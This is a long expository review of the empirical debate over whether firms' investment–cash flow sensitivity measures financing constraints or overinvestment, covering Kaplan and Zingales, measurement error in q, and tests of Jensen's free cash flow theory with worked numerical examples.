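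The argument began before the 1997 article appeared, when Kaplan and Zingales circulated its main findings in a 1995 working paper, *Do Financing Constraints Explain Why Investment is Correlated with Cash Flow?* Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen answered it in 1996 and published a later version of their answer, *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful*, in 2000. Kaplan and Zingales replied the same year in *Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities are not Valid Measures of Financing Constraints*.

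In their 1996 reply, Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen objected that managers may describe their finances in a self-serving way and that Kaplan and Zingales's five categories draw finer distinctions than such evidence allows. Kaplan and Zingales answered that managers are legally liable for false or missing information and would find it hard to mislead for fifteen years running. They also said that they had checked managers' statements against the accounts, and that if managers were reluctant to admit trouble, constrained firms would be harder to find.

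That last point also means the 85% may be too high, since a firm that hid a shortage of money would count as not having one. The ranking of the coefficients is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the statements. Kaplan and Zingales found a coefficient of 0.673 for the 13 firms whose earnings never fell below 2.5 times their interest payments. When they split the period in two and required earnings of at least 4.5 times interest, the coefficient was 0.801. Companies with a BBB credit rating typically had a ratio of about 3.8 at the time, so firms above 4.5 could presumably borrow on reasonable terms.

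A firm may hold a lot of cash because it expects trouble raising money later. Suppose it has 50 in the bank and a project with a q of 1.05 today, and expects one with a q of 1.5 next year that outsiders won't fund. It should pass up today's project and save the cash for next year's. Kaplan and Zingales would be right to say that it could have invested more, and Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen would be right to say that it is constrained.

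Kaplan and Zingales replied with the example of Microsoft, which few people would believe was financially constrained. In 1997 it had net income of $3.5 billion, no debt, and almost $9 billion in cash, 18 times its capital spending. Yet it would count as constrained if judged by either its lack of dividends or its large cash holdings, and its investment–cash flow coefficient of 0.53 for 1986 to 1997 would seem to confirm this. Microsoft is an extreme case, however, and a less wealthy firm with cash worth a few months of investment might well be holding it as a precaution.

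The precaution argument is a fair reason to doubt the 85%, but it doesn't explain the high coefficients. A firm keeps a reserve so that it can go on investing when its earnings drop, and Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen wrote in 1988 that such a reserve may make investment less sensitive to cash flow. The never-constrained firms typically held about twice as much cash, relative to their capital, as the likely constrained firms, but their investment followed their cash flow more closely. The possibly constrained firms held about as much cash as the never-constrained firms but had a far lower coefficient.

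A firm close to bankruptcy may have to hand any extra cash to its lenders, so its investment will not respond to cash flow. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied in 1996 that Kaplan and Zingales had mostly identified this kind of distress, rather than the ordinary financing difficulty of a healthy young firm that outsiders can't evaluate. The firms' accounts only partly support this. The median firm increased its debt by 27% of its capital in "likely constrained" years and by 15% in "possibly constrained" years, which a firm would not do if lenders were taking its cash. The objection fits the worst 2.6% of firm-years better, when debt hardly grew and earnings barely covered interest.

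Kaplan and Zingales also consider distress a severe form of constraint. If so, the objection supports their point, because by their account Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen accepted that distressed firms are likely to have lower coefficients than firms with milder problems. Whether or not distress counts as constraint, a researcher cannot take a low coefficient as a sign of easy finance, since a firm that can raise any amount and a firm that can raise nothing may both have one.

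Kaplan and Zingales studied only 49 firms, all fast-growing manufacturers that paid few dividends. The lowest coefficient in their 1997 results comes from a group of only eight. Fazzari and colleagues thought the firms were too alike to show meaningful differences in financial constraint.

Sean Cleary's 1999 article, *The Relationship Between Firm Investment and Financial Status*, answers much of this. According to Kaplan and Zingales, Cleary obtained similar results from a varied sample of more than 1,300 firms. The critics questioned whether distress affected this study too, but Cleary also found relatively low sensitivity at partially constrained firms, which were clearly not in distress. The pattern is harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of 49 companies because it also appears in a sample more than 25 times as large.

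Many earlier papers had reported higher coefficients at firms that seemed likely to be constrained, and the 1996 reply treated the Kaplan and Zingales result as a lone counterexample. Kaplan and Zingales suspected that journals had been more willing to publish studies that found financing mattered. They also pointed out that researchers often disagreed about which firms were constrained.

Japanese firms with a close tie to one main bank had lower coefficients than independent firms, and researchers concluded that the tie made finance easier to get. American firms that relied on a single bank had higher coefficients, and researchers concluded that the tie made finance harder to get. Some studies treated low debt as a sign that a firm could easily borrow more, and others as a sign that it was afraid to. If theory can explain either result, finding one of them doesn't confirm that the coefficient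 measures financing constraints.

In their 2000 comment, Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen argued that the Kaplan and Zingales model misses the comparison most studies make. The firms in the example above differ in how much cash they have, while most studies compare firms that differ in how expensive outside money is for them, regardless of their cash. They argued that if this cost rises more steeply for some firms, and the return curves bend equally for all firms, the firms with the steeper cost will have the higher sensitivity.

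A more constrained firm sometimes has a higher investment–cash flow sensitivity, but not always. If the cost of outside money rises twice as fast for the poor firm with 5 of its own cash, the firm invests 18 instead of 25 and its sensitivity rises from 0.56 to 0.61. If the cost instead rises at the original rate but every outside dollar also carries a flat charge of 50 cents, the firm invests 20 and its sensitivity falls to 0.47. Kaplan and Zingales show that sensitivity can move either way because a higher cost also reduces investment, which moves the firm to a steeper part of its return curve. The critics' condition holds that steepness fixed, but it changes with investment unless the curve is a straight line.

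Kaplan and Zingales clearly have the stronger argument on this point. They show that researchers cannot use the size of the cash flow coefficient to rank firms by financial constraint without knowing the shapes of curves that nobody can observe.

### Why firms with spare cash still followed it

The model is less able to explain the firms in Kaplan and Zingales's sample. In the model, a mildly constrained firm can have a higher sensitivity than a severely constrained one, but a firm with more cash than it can use should have a sensitivity of zero. Kaplan and Zingales say that the firms in their top two groups should face almost no extra cost of outside money, yet those firms had a coefficient of 0.702, and Hewlett-Packard's was above 1. The 1997 evidence therefore shows that a shortage of finance cannot be the main cause of the highest coefficients, and the model doesn't identify another.

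Kaplan and Zingales say as much in their reply, where they call why investment is sensitive to cash flow the more important question and do not claim to have answered it. They suspect the cause is excessive caution by managers. Managers who dislike relying on outsiders may base the year's investment budget on the year's earnings, even when a bank would lend or the firm has money left over from last year. Hewlett-Packard's principle of financing itself is consistent with this explanation.

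An overly cautious firm passes up good projects in a poor year, which is close to the opposite of overinvestment. Managers who spend whatever comes in, as in Jensen's theory, could produce the same coefficient. Kaplan and Zingales thought this unlikely at Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft, where managers owned a lot of shares. The never-constrained firms also had a median q of about 1.26 and sales growth of 19% a year, so most of them do not look like the mature, cash-rich businesses Jensen had in mind. Those businesses are more likely to be among the 334 high-payout firms, whose coefficient of 0.230 neither side examined as closely.

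Cash flow may also predict investment simply because q is measured badly. Good years bring both cash and good projects, so if q captures the change in prospects poorly, the regression will attribute some of its effect to cash flow. Kaplan and Zingales measured q as the simple ratio of market to book value, which is least accurate for firms with large cash holdings, and the coefficient on q was only 0.009 for the never-constrained firms against 0.070 for the likely constrained. When they left q out and related investment to the previous year's investment, sales, cash flow and debt, the least constrained firms again had the highest cash flow coefficients. But Gomes, in *Financing Investment*, found significant cash flow effects even without any financial frictions, and thought errors in measuring q were probably part of the reason.

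## Checking whether the cash flow coefficient is an artefact

A badly measured q is one of several reasons investment can follow cash flow at firms that neither lack money nor waste it. Researchers have to rule out these reasons before using the coefficient as evidence of overinvestment.

### What a badly measured q does to the regression

Suppose investment depends only on true q and rises by 4 cents per dollar of capital when q rises by 1. Suppose also that firms with better prospects earn more, so that a firm whose cash flow is 10 cents higher per dollar of capital has a true q that is 0.5 higher on average. That firm invests 2 cents more per dollar of capital on average, even though cash flow has no effect of its own.

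With true q in the regression, q would account for the whole 2 cents. Measured q contains errors, however. Some firms have a high measured q only because their shares are overpriced or their plant is undercounted, and they invest no more than other firms, which flattens the estimated slope. Statisticians call this attenuation. If the slope drops from 0.04 to 0.015, q accounts for only 0.75 cents of the extra investment. The other 1.25 cents show up as an effect of cash flow, with a coefficient of 0.125. In general,

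**Spurious cash flow coefficient = s × (β − b)**

where β is the true slope on q, b is the estimated slope, and s is how much q rises with one more unit of cash flow. Here s is 5, and 5 × 0.025 is 0.125.

The numbers come from *Measurement Error and the Relationship between Investment and q* (Erickson and Whited, 2000), which adds a second group of firms in which s is 15. This group's q has the same measurement errors and flattened slope, but its spurious coefficient is 0.375, three times that of the first group. The gap between groups that Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen relied on could therefore arise without any difference in the cost of outside money.

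Erickson and Whited saw the same pattern in their data on 737 American manufacturers from 1992 to 1995. The variance of cash flow was about three times as large among firms without a bond rating as among firms with one. When cash flow varies more, an extra dollar of it goes with a smaller rise in q, so s is lower. They suspected that this also explains the gaps other researchers had found. This explanation fits the 1988 results less easily, because cash flow varied most at the low-payout firms, which had the highest coefficient. Measurement error could still explain that gap if q rose much faster with cash flow at those firms or was measured much less accurately.

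### Recovering the true slope

Since nobody can observe true q, Erickson and Whited inferred the slope from the shape of the data. Let x be measured q and y be investment, after subtracting from each the part that cash flow predicts. Then x is the remaining true q plus an error, and y is β times the remaining true q plus an unrelated error. If the errors are independent of true q and of each other, they cancel out of two particular averages, which leaves

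**β = average of y²x ÷ average of yx²**

Suppose the remaining true q is 4 for a fifth of firms and −1 for the rest, and that the error in measuring it is equally likely to be +2 or −2. An ordinary regression would then give only half the true slope, while the formula would give all of it. The formula works because a few firms have a very high q. If q were symmetric around its average, both averages in the formula would be zero and it would give no answer.

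| Estimate | Ordinary regression | After correcting for error in q |
|---|---|---|
| Slope on q | 0.014 | 0.033 to 0.045 |
| Cash flow coefficient, firms with a bond rating | 0.392 | −0.041 to 0.105 |
| Cash flow coefficient, firms without one | 0.074 | −0.089 to −0.023 |
| Share of the variation in investment explained | 22% | 38% to 44% |

The ranges come from three versions of the correction. None of the corrected cash flow coefficients differs significantly from zero. Erickson and Whited also generated 10,000 artificial samples in which cash flow had no effect on investment, and the ordinary regression still gave an average coefficient of 0.387 for rated firms. They designed these samples to reproduce their ordinary estimates, so the exercise shows only that error in q could produce the whole coefficient.

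The corrected estimate for rated firms has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the true coefficient could be 0.2. For unrated firms the margin is about 0.1, which makes a coefficient above 0.08 unlikely. The method also failed when Erickson and Whited compared each firm with its own average, because the data were then not skewed enough. They therefore compared firms with one another, so lasting differences between firms could affect their results. The 1988 regression avoided this by comparing a firm's good years with its bad ones.

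They cautioned that a coefficient of zero doesn't mean that finance is irrelevant. A firm that struggles to raise money may discount future profits more heavily, which lowers its marginal q, so q would already reflect the constraint. Their results don't settle Jensen's question either, because they sorted firms by size and bond rating and didn't isolate mature, low-q firms with spare cash.

### Replacing share prices with analysts' forecasts

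Another remedy is to measure q better, for example by using analysts' forecasts. *Investment Behavior, Observable Expectations, and Internal Funds* (Cummins, Hassett and Oliner, 2006) found that investment responded significantly to a forecast-based measure but not to cash flow, even at firms that researchers usually consider short of finance. In the 1999 draft, a 1% improvement in prospects generally raised the investment rate by more than 1%. Erickson and Whited's corrected estimates imply a response of only about 0.4% to 0.65%.

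Carpenter and Guariglia (2007), in *Investment Behaviour, Observable Expectations, and Internal Funds*, reran Cummins and colleagues' study with its original data and programs. Cummins and colleagues had found that cash flow was significant with the ordinary q but not with their own. That comparison came from a simple model that failed its diagnostic tests. A model that allows for the previous year's investment passed them, but Cummins and colleagues had not reported its results with the ordinary q alone. Carpenter and Guariglia found that cash flow was insignificant there too, except at firms with a bond rating. When they added years that the original study had left out, cash flow was insignificant in both models with either q.

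The forecasts therefore can't have removed a cash flow effect, because the data showed no reliable effect in the first place. Carpenter and Guariglia attributed this to the sample. Analysts mostly follow successful companies, and about 98% of the observations had positive cash flow, compared with slightly under three-quarters among all American listed companies. Firms like these seldom lack finance, so the study provides little evidence about financing constraints.

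It is more relevant to overinvestment, since companies with plenty of cash are the ones that can waste it. If many of them spent whatever cash came in, the coefficient should have been positive. But analysts expected these firms' earnings to grow by about 12% a year, so most were probably not the stagnant businesses Jensen described.

### Cash flow as news about the firm's prospects

Even an accurate q can be a poor guide to this year's investment. Consider a young company with capital of 100 and a market value of 400, most of it from products it hopes to launch years from now. If investors become more hopeful about those products, the company's value may rise by 50 and its q by 0.5, with no change in its cash flow or current plans. If its one existing product sells unexpectedly well, its value may rise by only 10 and its q by 0.1, but it takes in more cash and starts building a second factory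 at once. Cash flow will therefore track the company's investment better than q does, even if the company could borrow any amount.

Alti (2003), in *How Sensitive Is Investment to Cash Flow When Financing Is Frictionless?*, modelled firms that raise money without difficulty to see how large the effect could be. The model's cash flow coefficients were very similar in size to those in real data. They were also higher for fast-growing firms that paid low dividends, because q is a noisier guide to these firms' near-term plans. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen had considered such firms short of finance.

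Kim, Song and Wang, in *Investment Functions with q in the Presence of Unobserved Persistent Shocks*, write that cash flow predicts investment in Gomes's frictionless model because it moves with changes in the firm's technology. Abel, in *The Analytics of Investment Q and Cash Flow*, starts from a model in which average and marginal q are always equal and shows how measurement error in q is enough to give cash flow a nonzero coefficient.

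These models show that news could explain the coefficient. Gilchrist and Himmelberg (1999), in *Investment*, tried to test this by removing the news from cash flow. They estimated the return on additional capital from each firm's ratio of sales to capital, adjusted for its industry. Cash flow also depends on interest, taxes and fixed costs, so it can change when the return on additional capital doesn't. For example, if two firms have the same sales per dollar of capital, the one with more debt has less cash left after interest.

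When cash flow rose for reasons unrelated to the return on capital, investment rose substantially and stayed higher for some time. The return on capital then stayed the same or fell, though it should have risen if the extra cash had been a sign of better prospects. For the average firm, financial factors made investment respond about 25% more strongly to good times over the first few years.

Overinvestment would also produce this pattern, because the cash would go into projects that don't improve returns. But Gilchrist and Himmelberg found little or no financial effect at firms with a bond rating, which include most of the large, established companies in Jensen's account. In Erickson and Whited's ordinary regression, the cash flow coefficient was larger at rated firms than at unrated ones. The two studies used different years and methods, and their results differ on which firms respond more,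 which is a reason not to rely on either comparison.

A cash flow coefficient that comes from a financing constraint doesn't always mean the firm is giving up projects for lack of cash this year. *An Analytic Framework for Interpreting Investment Regressions* describes firms that have enough money for this year's investment but might run short later. That possibility affects average and marginal q differently, so average q mismeasures marginal q and cash flow gets a positive coefficient.

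### The balance-sheet identity

A newer criticism is that investment and cash flow are linked by arithmetic. A firm's sources and uses of money have to balance, so

**Investment = cash flow + the rest**

where the rest is new long-term debt and share capital, minus dividends, depreciation and increases in working capital and other assets. Sánchez-Vidal (2025), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Accounting Semi-Identity Problem's Pervasiveness and Severity*, argues that leaving out the rest distorts the cash flow coefficient. In his example a firm has cash flow of $7 million, a rest of −$2 million, and investment of $5 million, so 5 = 7 − 2. Without the −2, he says, the coefficient has to fall to 0.714 to make 5 = 0.714 × 7.

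To measure the problem, he asked for the data behind 52 published articles that had used the cash flow regression. He received two datasets, although 19 of the articles had said their data were available on request or something similar. He added seven from his own earlier work. The nine datasets covered firms in Spain, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and a group of 31 European countries.

He ran the regression on each of nine datasets, first with cash flow alone and then with an extra variable equal to cash flow if the rest was positive and zero if it was negative. In the first regression, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.30, and cash flow explained between almost none and 8% of the variation in investment. The extra variable was significant in all nine datasets. In a sample of 4,865 Spanish companies, it raised the share of variation explained from 2.0% to 39.3%. On average, it accounted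 for 83.57% of what the fuller regression explained, with at least 78% in eight of the datasets and 15.87% in the other. He concluded that the relationship researchers had been measuring is largely spurious.

The test can't show that the cash flow coefficient is an artefact. The added variable indicates whether a firm invests more than its cash flow, so it already contains information about the investment that the regression is trying to explain. If 100 firms each have cash flow of 10 and toss a coin to decide whether to invest 5 or 15, the indicator is positive only for the firms that invest 15, so it predicts investment perfectly even though investment is random. Similarly, a variable showing whether each son is taller than his father would greatly improve a prediction of sons' heights from their fathers' heights, but it wouldn't show that the link between the two is spurious.

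The arithmetic example has a problem too. A regression estimates how investment differs between firms or years, not the ratio of one firm's investment to its cash flow. If a second firm has cash flow of 10 and the same rest of −2, it invests 8. Investment is then 3 higher when cash flow is 3 higher, which gives a slope of 1, and the −2 goes into the regression's constant. For any set of firms, when cash flow is the only variable,

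**Slope = 1 + change in the rest for each extra dollar of cash flow**

If firms pay out every extra dollar of cash flow as dividends, the rest of the identity falls by a dollar and the slope is zero. If they pay out 60 cents and invest 40, the slope is 0.4. The identity holds in both cases, and the coefficient depends on how firms chose to use the money, which is what the regression is supposed to measure. His regressions also leave out q, so they can't show how much of the coefficient would survive in Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen's regression.

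Sánchez-Vidal warns that sorting firms by how much they invest, or by whether they issue shares, also tends to sort them by the sign of the regression residual. The two groups' cash flow coefficients can then differ because of how the researcher formed the groups. Kaplan and Zingales worried about a version of this problem when they sorted firms by their financial history.

Erickson and Whited noticed another arithmetic link, which their correction doesn't remove. Researchers divide investment, cash flow and the market value of capital by the same estimate of the firm's capital. Suppose two firms each have capital of 100, cash flow of 20 and investment of 10, but one firm's accounts show capital of only 50. That firm's measured cash flow ratio is 0.40 and its investment ratio is 0.20, compared with 0.20 and 0.10 at the other. Comparing the two gives a slope of investment on cash flow of 0.5,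 although the firms behave identically. Measured q is also too high at the firm with understated capital, so including q removes some of the false slope but not necessarily all of it.

### Why the coefficient has shrunk

Liao, Nolte and Pawlina (2023) report in *Can Capital Adjustment Costs Explain the Decline in Investment–Cash Flow Sensitivity?* that the link between investment and cash flow has weakened since at least the 1970s and had almost disappeared by the late 2000s. Huafeng Chen and Shaojun Chen argued in 2012 that the cash flow coefficient is not a valid measure of financing constraints, because it declined while firms still faced them.

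Jonathan and Katharina Lewellen disagreed in 2016, after studying American firms from 1971 to 2009 and correcting for error in q. An extra dollar of cash flow over the current and previous year went with about 32 cents of extra investment at the firms least likely to be financially constrained and about 63 cents at those most likely to be. They thought both financing constraints and free cash flow problems contributed to this relationship. Counting the previous year's cash flow makes a difference because a firm may approve a plant in one year and pay for it in the next.

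The newest estimates are closer to zero. Kim and colleagues used 149,429 yearly observations on American public firms from 1975 to 2021. They corrected for error in q and for lasting changes that researchers can't observe, such as a new technology that makes equipment cheaper to install. Such a change could raise investment, q and cash flow together.

| Type of investment | Period | Ordinary regression | After corrections |
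|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and equipment | 1975–2009 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Plant and equipment | 2010–2021 | 0.002 (not significant) | −0.005 (not significant) |
| Plant and equipment | 1975–2021 | 0.010 | 0.003 (not significant) |
| Physical and intangible together | 1975–2021 | 0.105 | 0.031 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 1988 estimates of 0.23 to 0.46, because Kim and colleagues also held firm size and employment fixed and included far more kinds of firms. Many of those firms lose money, which flattens the slope of investment against cash flow. Suppose one firm has cash flow of 20 and invests 10, and another has cash flow of 40 and invests 20, which gives a slope of 0.5. Adding a start-up with cash flow of −100 that invests 5 lowers the slope to 0.08, although the profitable firms behave as before. A test for wasted cash should therefore exclude firms without positive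 cash flow.

Researchers have proposed several causes for the decline. In 2009, James Brown and Bruce Petersen pointed to rising research spending and to changes in the stock market that made it easier for firms to raise money. If firms now put their extra cash into research, a regression that counts only plant and equipment as investment will miss it. The coefficient in the last row of the table stays significant when investment includes intangibles, which supports this explanation. But this result depends on the convention of counting 30% of administrative spending as investment, which adds the same amount to investment and to cash flow. If some of that spending is a running cost, the two will rise together for no economic reason.

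Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Why Did the Investment–Cash Flow Sensitivity Decline over Time?*, think cash flow was informative because it showed how productive a firm's physical capital was. Newer kinds of firms rely less on physical capital, and their cash flow is harder to predict, so they can infer less from a good year about what to build. If that is right, much of the old coefficient reflected information about investment opportunities, and its disappearance is weak evidence on whether managers stopped wasting money.

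Liao and colleagues attribute the decline to higher adjustment costs, which they link to firms' growing stock of knowledge. In the earlier formula for investment, a firm with a q of 1.5 invests 15% of its capital a year if g, which sets the adjustment cost, is 10, but only 12.5% if g is 20. Higher adjustment costs would make investment respond less to everything, including cash and q, but the corrected estimates show no weakening in the response to q. Kim and colleagues put the slope on q at 0.013 before 2010 and 0.017 afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance. Higher adjustment costs may still explain the earlier decades, when most of the decline took place.

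### Checks to run

An analyst who finds a positive cash flow coefficient can first calculate how much error in q would be needed to explain all of it. If the coefficient is 0.10, the estimated slope on q is 0.015, and q rises by 4 with each extra unit of cash flow, then by the earlier formula the true slope would have to be 0.015 + 0.10/4, or 0.04. The estimated slope would be 38% of the true one. The ordinary regression slope was between 31% and 42% of the corrected slope in Erickson and Whited's data, and about 35% in Kim and colleagues' data, so error in q could easily account for this coefficient. If the coefficient were 0.40 instead, the true slope would have to be 0.115. The estimated slope would be only 13% of that, and error in q would be an unlikely explanation on its own.

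The remaining checks are changes to the regression:

1. Use standard q, total q and, where analysts follow the firms, a q based on their forecasts. If the coefficient shrinks as q explains investment better, what remains is probably at least partly error too.
2. Apply a statistical correction for error in q, and preferably two that rest on different assumptions. Erickson and Whited (2012), in *Treating Measurement Error in Tobin's q*, compared three kinds and found that each can be biased when its assumptions fail.
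3. Drop loss-making firms and years of very fast growth, and see whether the coefficient depends on them.
4. Divide by something other than the capital stock, such as the previous year's total assets.
5. Sort firms by features that they had before the period begins, never by how much they invested or whether they issued shares during it.
6. Estimate each decade separately, and include research spending as well as plant and equipment.
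7. Test whether spending on materials and other inputs that a firm can adjust quickly also follows its financial resources. Caggese (2007), in *Testing Financing Constraints on Firm Investment Using Variable Capital*, shows in a model that this link is a reliable sign of a financing constraint, even when firms can't easily reverse their investment in plant.

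## Separating overinvestment from a shortage of finance

A cash flow coefficient that remains after all these checks may still reflect either a shortage of finance or overinvestment, because it does not measure what the investment earned.

Vogt (1997) says in *Cash Flow and Capital Spending* that firms should build up cash if outside finance is expensive for them and pay it out if they are wasting it.

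In the Lewellens' study, the firms with the easiest access to finance invested about 32 cents of each extra dollar of cash flow. CFA Institute's *Investment and Cash Flow* (2017), a summary of the study, reports that these firms also spent 18 cents on dividends, 29 on buybacks and 24 on repaying debt. Empire-building managers would be unlikely to return 71 cents of each extra dollar to shareholders and lenders. But the average could include a few firms that kept everything, and the 32 cents could still have gone into poor projects.

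### Testing whether the response to cash depends on q

A shortage of finance can only hold back firms with good prospects, while Jensen expected waste where good projects had run out. Researchers therefore add q multiplied by cash flow to the regression:

**I/K = firm effect + year effect + β × q + (γ + δ × q) × (CF/K) + error**

The response of investment to a dollar of cash flow is now γ + δq, so it can differ between firms. If δ is positive, investment follows cash more closely at high-q firms, as expected if firms are short of finance, while a negative δ means it does so at low-q firms, as expected if firms overinvest. With γ = 0.30 and δ = −0.10, a firm with a q of 0.7 invests 23 cents of an extra dollar and a firm with a q of 2 invests 10 cents.

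A negative δ does not by itself show waste, because a shortage of finance can also make the response of investment to cash flow fall as q rises. Of the earlier example firms that could not borrow, the one whose projects had a q of 1.1 had a coefficient of 1, while the one whose projects had a q of 2 had a coefficient of zero because it would sell shares rather than cut investment.

The 23-cent response at a q of 0.7 is more informative than the slope. Below the tax-adjusted threshold of 0.75, a firm that serves its shareholders would pay out an extra dollar, so if the only problem were a shortage of finance, the response would be zero. This reasoning fails if average q is a poor guide to the firm's new projects. The steelmaker with outdated mills had an average q of 0.67 and a new plant with a q of 1.5. If outsiders judged the firm by its old mills and refused to lend, its investment would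 follow its cash closely and would be counted as wasteful under the test.

The effects of waste and a shortage of finance on δ can also cancel out. If half the firms in a sample have a q of 0.8 and waste 40 cents of each extra dollar, and the other half have a q of 2 and invest 40 cents of each extra dollar in projects they could not otherwise afford, δ is zero although both problems are severe.

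Vogt (1994), in *The Cash Flow/investment Relationship*, used this approach on American manufacturers and found signs of overinvestment in some firms and of a shortage of finance in others. The evidence of overinvestment was strongest in large firms that paid low dividends and invested in tangible assets. Signs of a shortage appeared in smaller low-dividend firms and in less tangible investments. This division is plausible because large firms can usually raise money easily and lenders accept buildings and machines as security. A shortage of finance is therefore unlikely to explain why a large firm's plant spending follows its cash flow.

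Research on Japanese firms reached the opposite conclusion. Takeo Hoshi, Anil Kashyap and David Scharfstein divided the firms at the median q and found that investment was less sensitive to cash flow at low-q firms than at high-q firms, which is evidence against overinvestment.

### Dutch firms and the choice of dividing line

The Netherlands is a good place to look for overinvestment because Dutch shareholders have had little power over managers. Many large companies operate under a legal "structured regime" that gives the supervisory board powers shareholders would otherwise hold, such as choosing the management. Degryse and de Jong (2006), in *Investment and internal finance*, found a substantially larger cash flow coefficient at low-q Dutch firms than at high-q ones.

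The 2001 draft by Degryse and de Jong covers 132 non-financial firms listed in Amsterdam between 1993 and 1998. They compared the third of firms with the lowest average q to the rest, which put the dividing line at 1.07. They also tried dividing the firms at the median, as the Japanese study did.

| Dividing line | Coefficient, firms below the line | Coefficient, firms above the line | Significant difference? |
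|---|---|---|---|
| q of 1.07 (lowest third) | 0.558 | 0.161 | Yes |
| q of 1.20 (median) | 0.225 | 0.172 | No |

The result depends heavily on the dividing line. Moving it from 1.07 to 1.20 added only about 22 firms to the low-q group but cut the group's coefficient by more than half. Waste may be confined to the firms with the worst prospects, as Jensen's theory would suggest. The lowest third's coefficient of 0.558 may also depend largely on a few unusual firms, since that group contains only about 44. When Degryse and de Jong added q multiplied by cash flow instead of dividing the firms into groups, the coefficient on that term, δ, was slightly negative but not statistically significant.

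Their evidence on debt is more persuasive. Low-q firms with more debt had a lower cash flow coefficient, and the effect was stronger for bank debt. High-q firms with more bank debt had a higher coefficient. One would expect this if debt stops managers wasting money at low-q firms and makes further borrowing harder at high-q ones. The low-q result could also arise because a heavily indebted firm in difficulty may have to use its extra cash to repay the bank.

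Low-q firms with the structured regime or takeover defences also had a higher coefficient, while dividends and large outside shareholders made no significant difference. A shortage of finance doesn't easily explain why rules that weaken shareholders would make investment follow cash flow more closely.

### What happens when firms borrow

Low-q firms that pay small dividends are hard to classify. They fit Jensen's description of firms that overinvest, but Carpenter (1994), in *Finance Constraints or Free Cash Flow?*, calls them the quintessential financially constrained firms, because outsiders consider them poor risks. Carpenter therefore examined how investment responds to new debt among American manufacturers from 1980 to 1990. A firm short of finance should invest more when it borrows, while a wasteful firm that borrows to pay its shareholders should invest less, because interest payments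 take up the cash its managers would have spent.

Investment rose strongly with new debt at firms with a low q or low dividends, but new debt made little difference at firms with a high q and high dividends. Carpenter concluded that most of the evidence pointed to a shortage of finance. But a manager who wants a larger firm would invest a loan in poor projects, so the strong response at low-q firms is also consistent with overinvestment.

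A small group of low-q firms allowed a better test because they had used new long-term debt to buy back shares, the remedy Jensen recommended. After the buyback, their investment responded less to both debt and internal finance. This supports the theory for those firms but doesn't show how many others wasted money.

Sorting firms into wasteful and constrained groups also assumes that each firm has only one of these problems. Hovakimian and Hovakimian (2005), in *Cash Flow Sensitivity of Investment*, found both problems at the same firms in different years. They calculated a separate sensitivity for each of 7,176 American firms between 1985 and 2003 by comparing its ordinary average investment with an average weighted toward years of high cash flow.

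Suppose a firm has cash flow of 10% of its capital in one year and 50% in the next, and invests 10% and then 40%. Its average investment is 25%, or 35% if each year is weighted by its cash flow. The difference, 10 percentage points, is the firm's investment–cash flow sensitivity. Hovakimian and Hovakimian classified 3,007 firms as sensitive because this difference exceeded 5 points using either the current or the previous year's cash flow.

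The sensitive firms invested twice as much in their high-cash years as in their low-cash years. They invested less than industry peers with similar market-to-book ratios when cash was low, and more when it was high. The timing of their investment shifted by three to four years on average, and they invested more than these peers over the whole period.

Hovakimian and Hovakimian count a firm as overinvesting when it invests more than similar firms, which does not show that its projects earn less than the cost of capital. The firms whose investment was sensitive to cash flow were also smaller and faster-growing than the rest, and they saved cash in good years to pay for investment in bad ones. Managers who wanted to spend whatever came in would not save it. Hovakimian and Hovakimian thought overconfidence explained this pattern better than empire building alone.

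### Richardson's estimate of overinvestment

In 2006 the accounting researcher Scott Richardson tried to measure overinvestment directly. He estimated how much each firm should have invested, treated anything above that as overinvestment, and asked whether it rose with free cash flow. Guariglia and Yang (2012), in *A balancing act*, applied his method to Chinese firms in these steps:

1. Take the firm's capital spending for the year, minus what it received from selling plant and equipment.
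2. Subtract depreciation and amortisation, which stand in for the cost of maintaining existing assets. The remainder is new investment.
3. Run a regression across all firms that predicts new investment from the previous year's new investment, q, cash, size, return on assets and debt, and from the firm's years on the stock market, its industry and the year.
4. Subtract predicted from actual new investment. A positive difference counts as overinvestment and a negative one as underinvestment.
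5. Subtract maintenance and predicted new investment from operating cash flow. This gives an estimate of free cash flow in Jensen's sense.
6. Test whether overinvestment is higher at firms with more free cash flow.

Richardson measured growth opportunities by comparing the value of a firm's shares with the value of its existing business. He assumed a 12% cost of capital and that profits above this level shrink to 62% of their previous size each year. A firm with a book value of 100 and operating earnings of 20 earns 8 more than the required 12. Its future excess profits are worth 8 × 0.62/(1.12 − 0.62), or about 10, so its existing business is worth about 110. If its shares sell for 150 in total, investors are paying about 40 for growth.

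The average firm in his sample invested 13.1% of its assets a year, of which 5.7% was maintenance. A firm with those proportions, assets of 1,000 and operating cash flow of 140 might look like this:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | | 131 |
| Maintenance | Depreciation and amortisation | 57 |
| New investment | 131 − 57 | 74 |
| Predicted new investment | From the regression | 50 |
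| Overinvestment | 74 − 50 | 24 |
| Free cash flow | 140 − 57 − 50 | 33 |

The firm's accounting free cash flow is 9 because it has spent 131 of its 140. Richardson's measure adds back the 24 that the firm supposedly should not have invested.

Richardson (2006) found that overinvestment was concentrated in the firms with the most free cash flow, as Jensen's theory predicts. Some governance features, such as activist shareholders, seemed to reduce it. Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of "Overinvestment of free cash flow"*, accepted that investment was excessively sensitive to cash flow but found the evidence on the cause unconvincing because of conceptual and implementation problems.

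One problem is that the difference between actual and predicted investment includes everything the regression leaves out. If the firm in the table found a profitable project that the regression could not detect, the 24 measured as overinvestment was not wasted. Predicted investment was then 24 too low, and free cash flow should be 9 instead of 33. The same error inflates both overinvestment and free cash flow, which creates a positive correlation between them.

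An error in predicted investment can make firms appear to overinvest their free cash flow, because it affects the measures of both overinvestment and free cash flow. Suppose no firm wastes anything, but the prediction is 24 too low for half the firms and 24 too high for the rest. If true free cash flow has a standard deviation of 48 and is unrelated to these errors, the final step of Richardson's method would show firms overinvesting 20 cents of every dollar of free cash flow. Richardson acknowledged that his model could be wrong, but replied that his measure only had to be correlated with true overinvestment. That reply addresses random noise in the measure, but not an error shared with free cash flow. A better defence is his finding that the two measures were linked mainly where free cash flow was positive, since the shared error should link them whether it is positive or negative.

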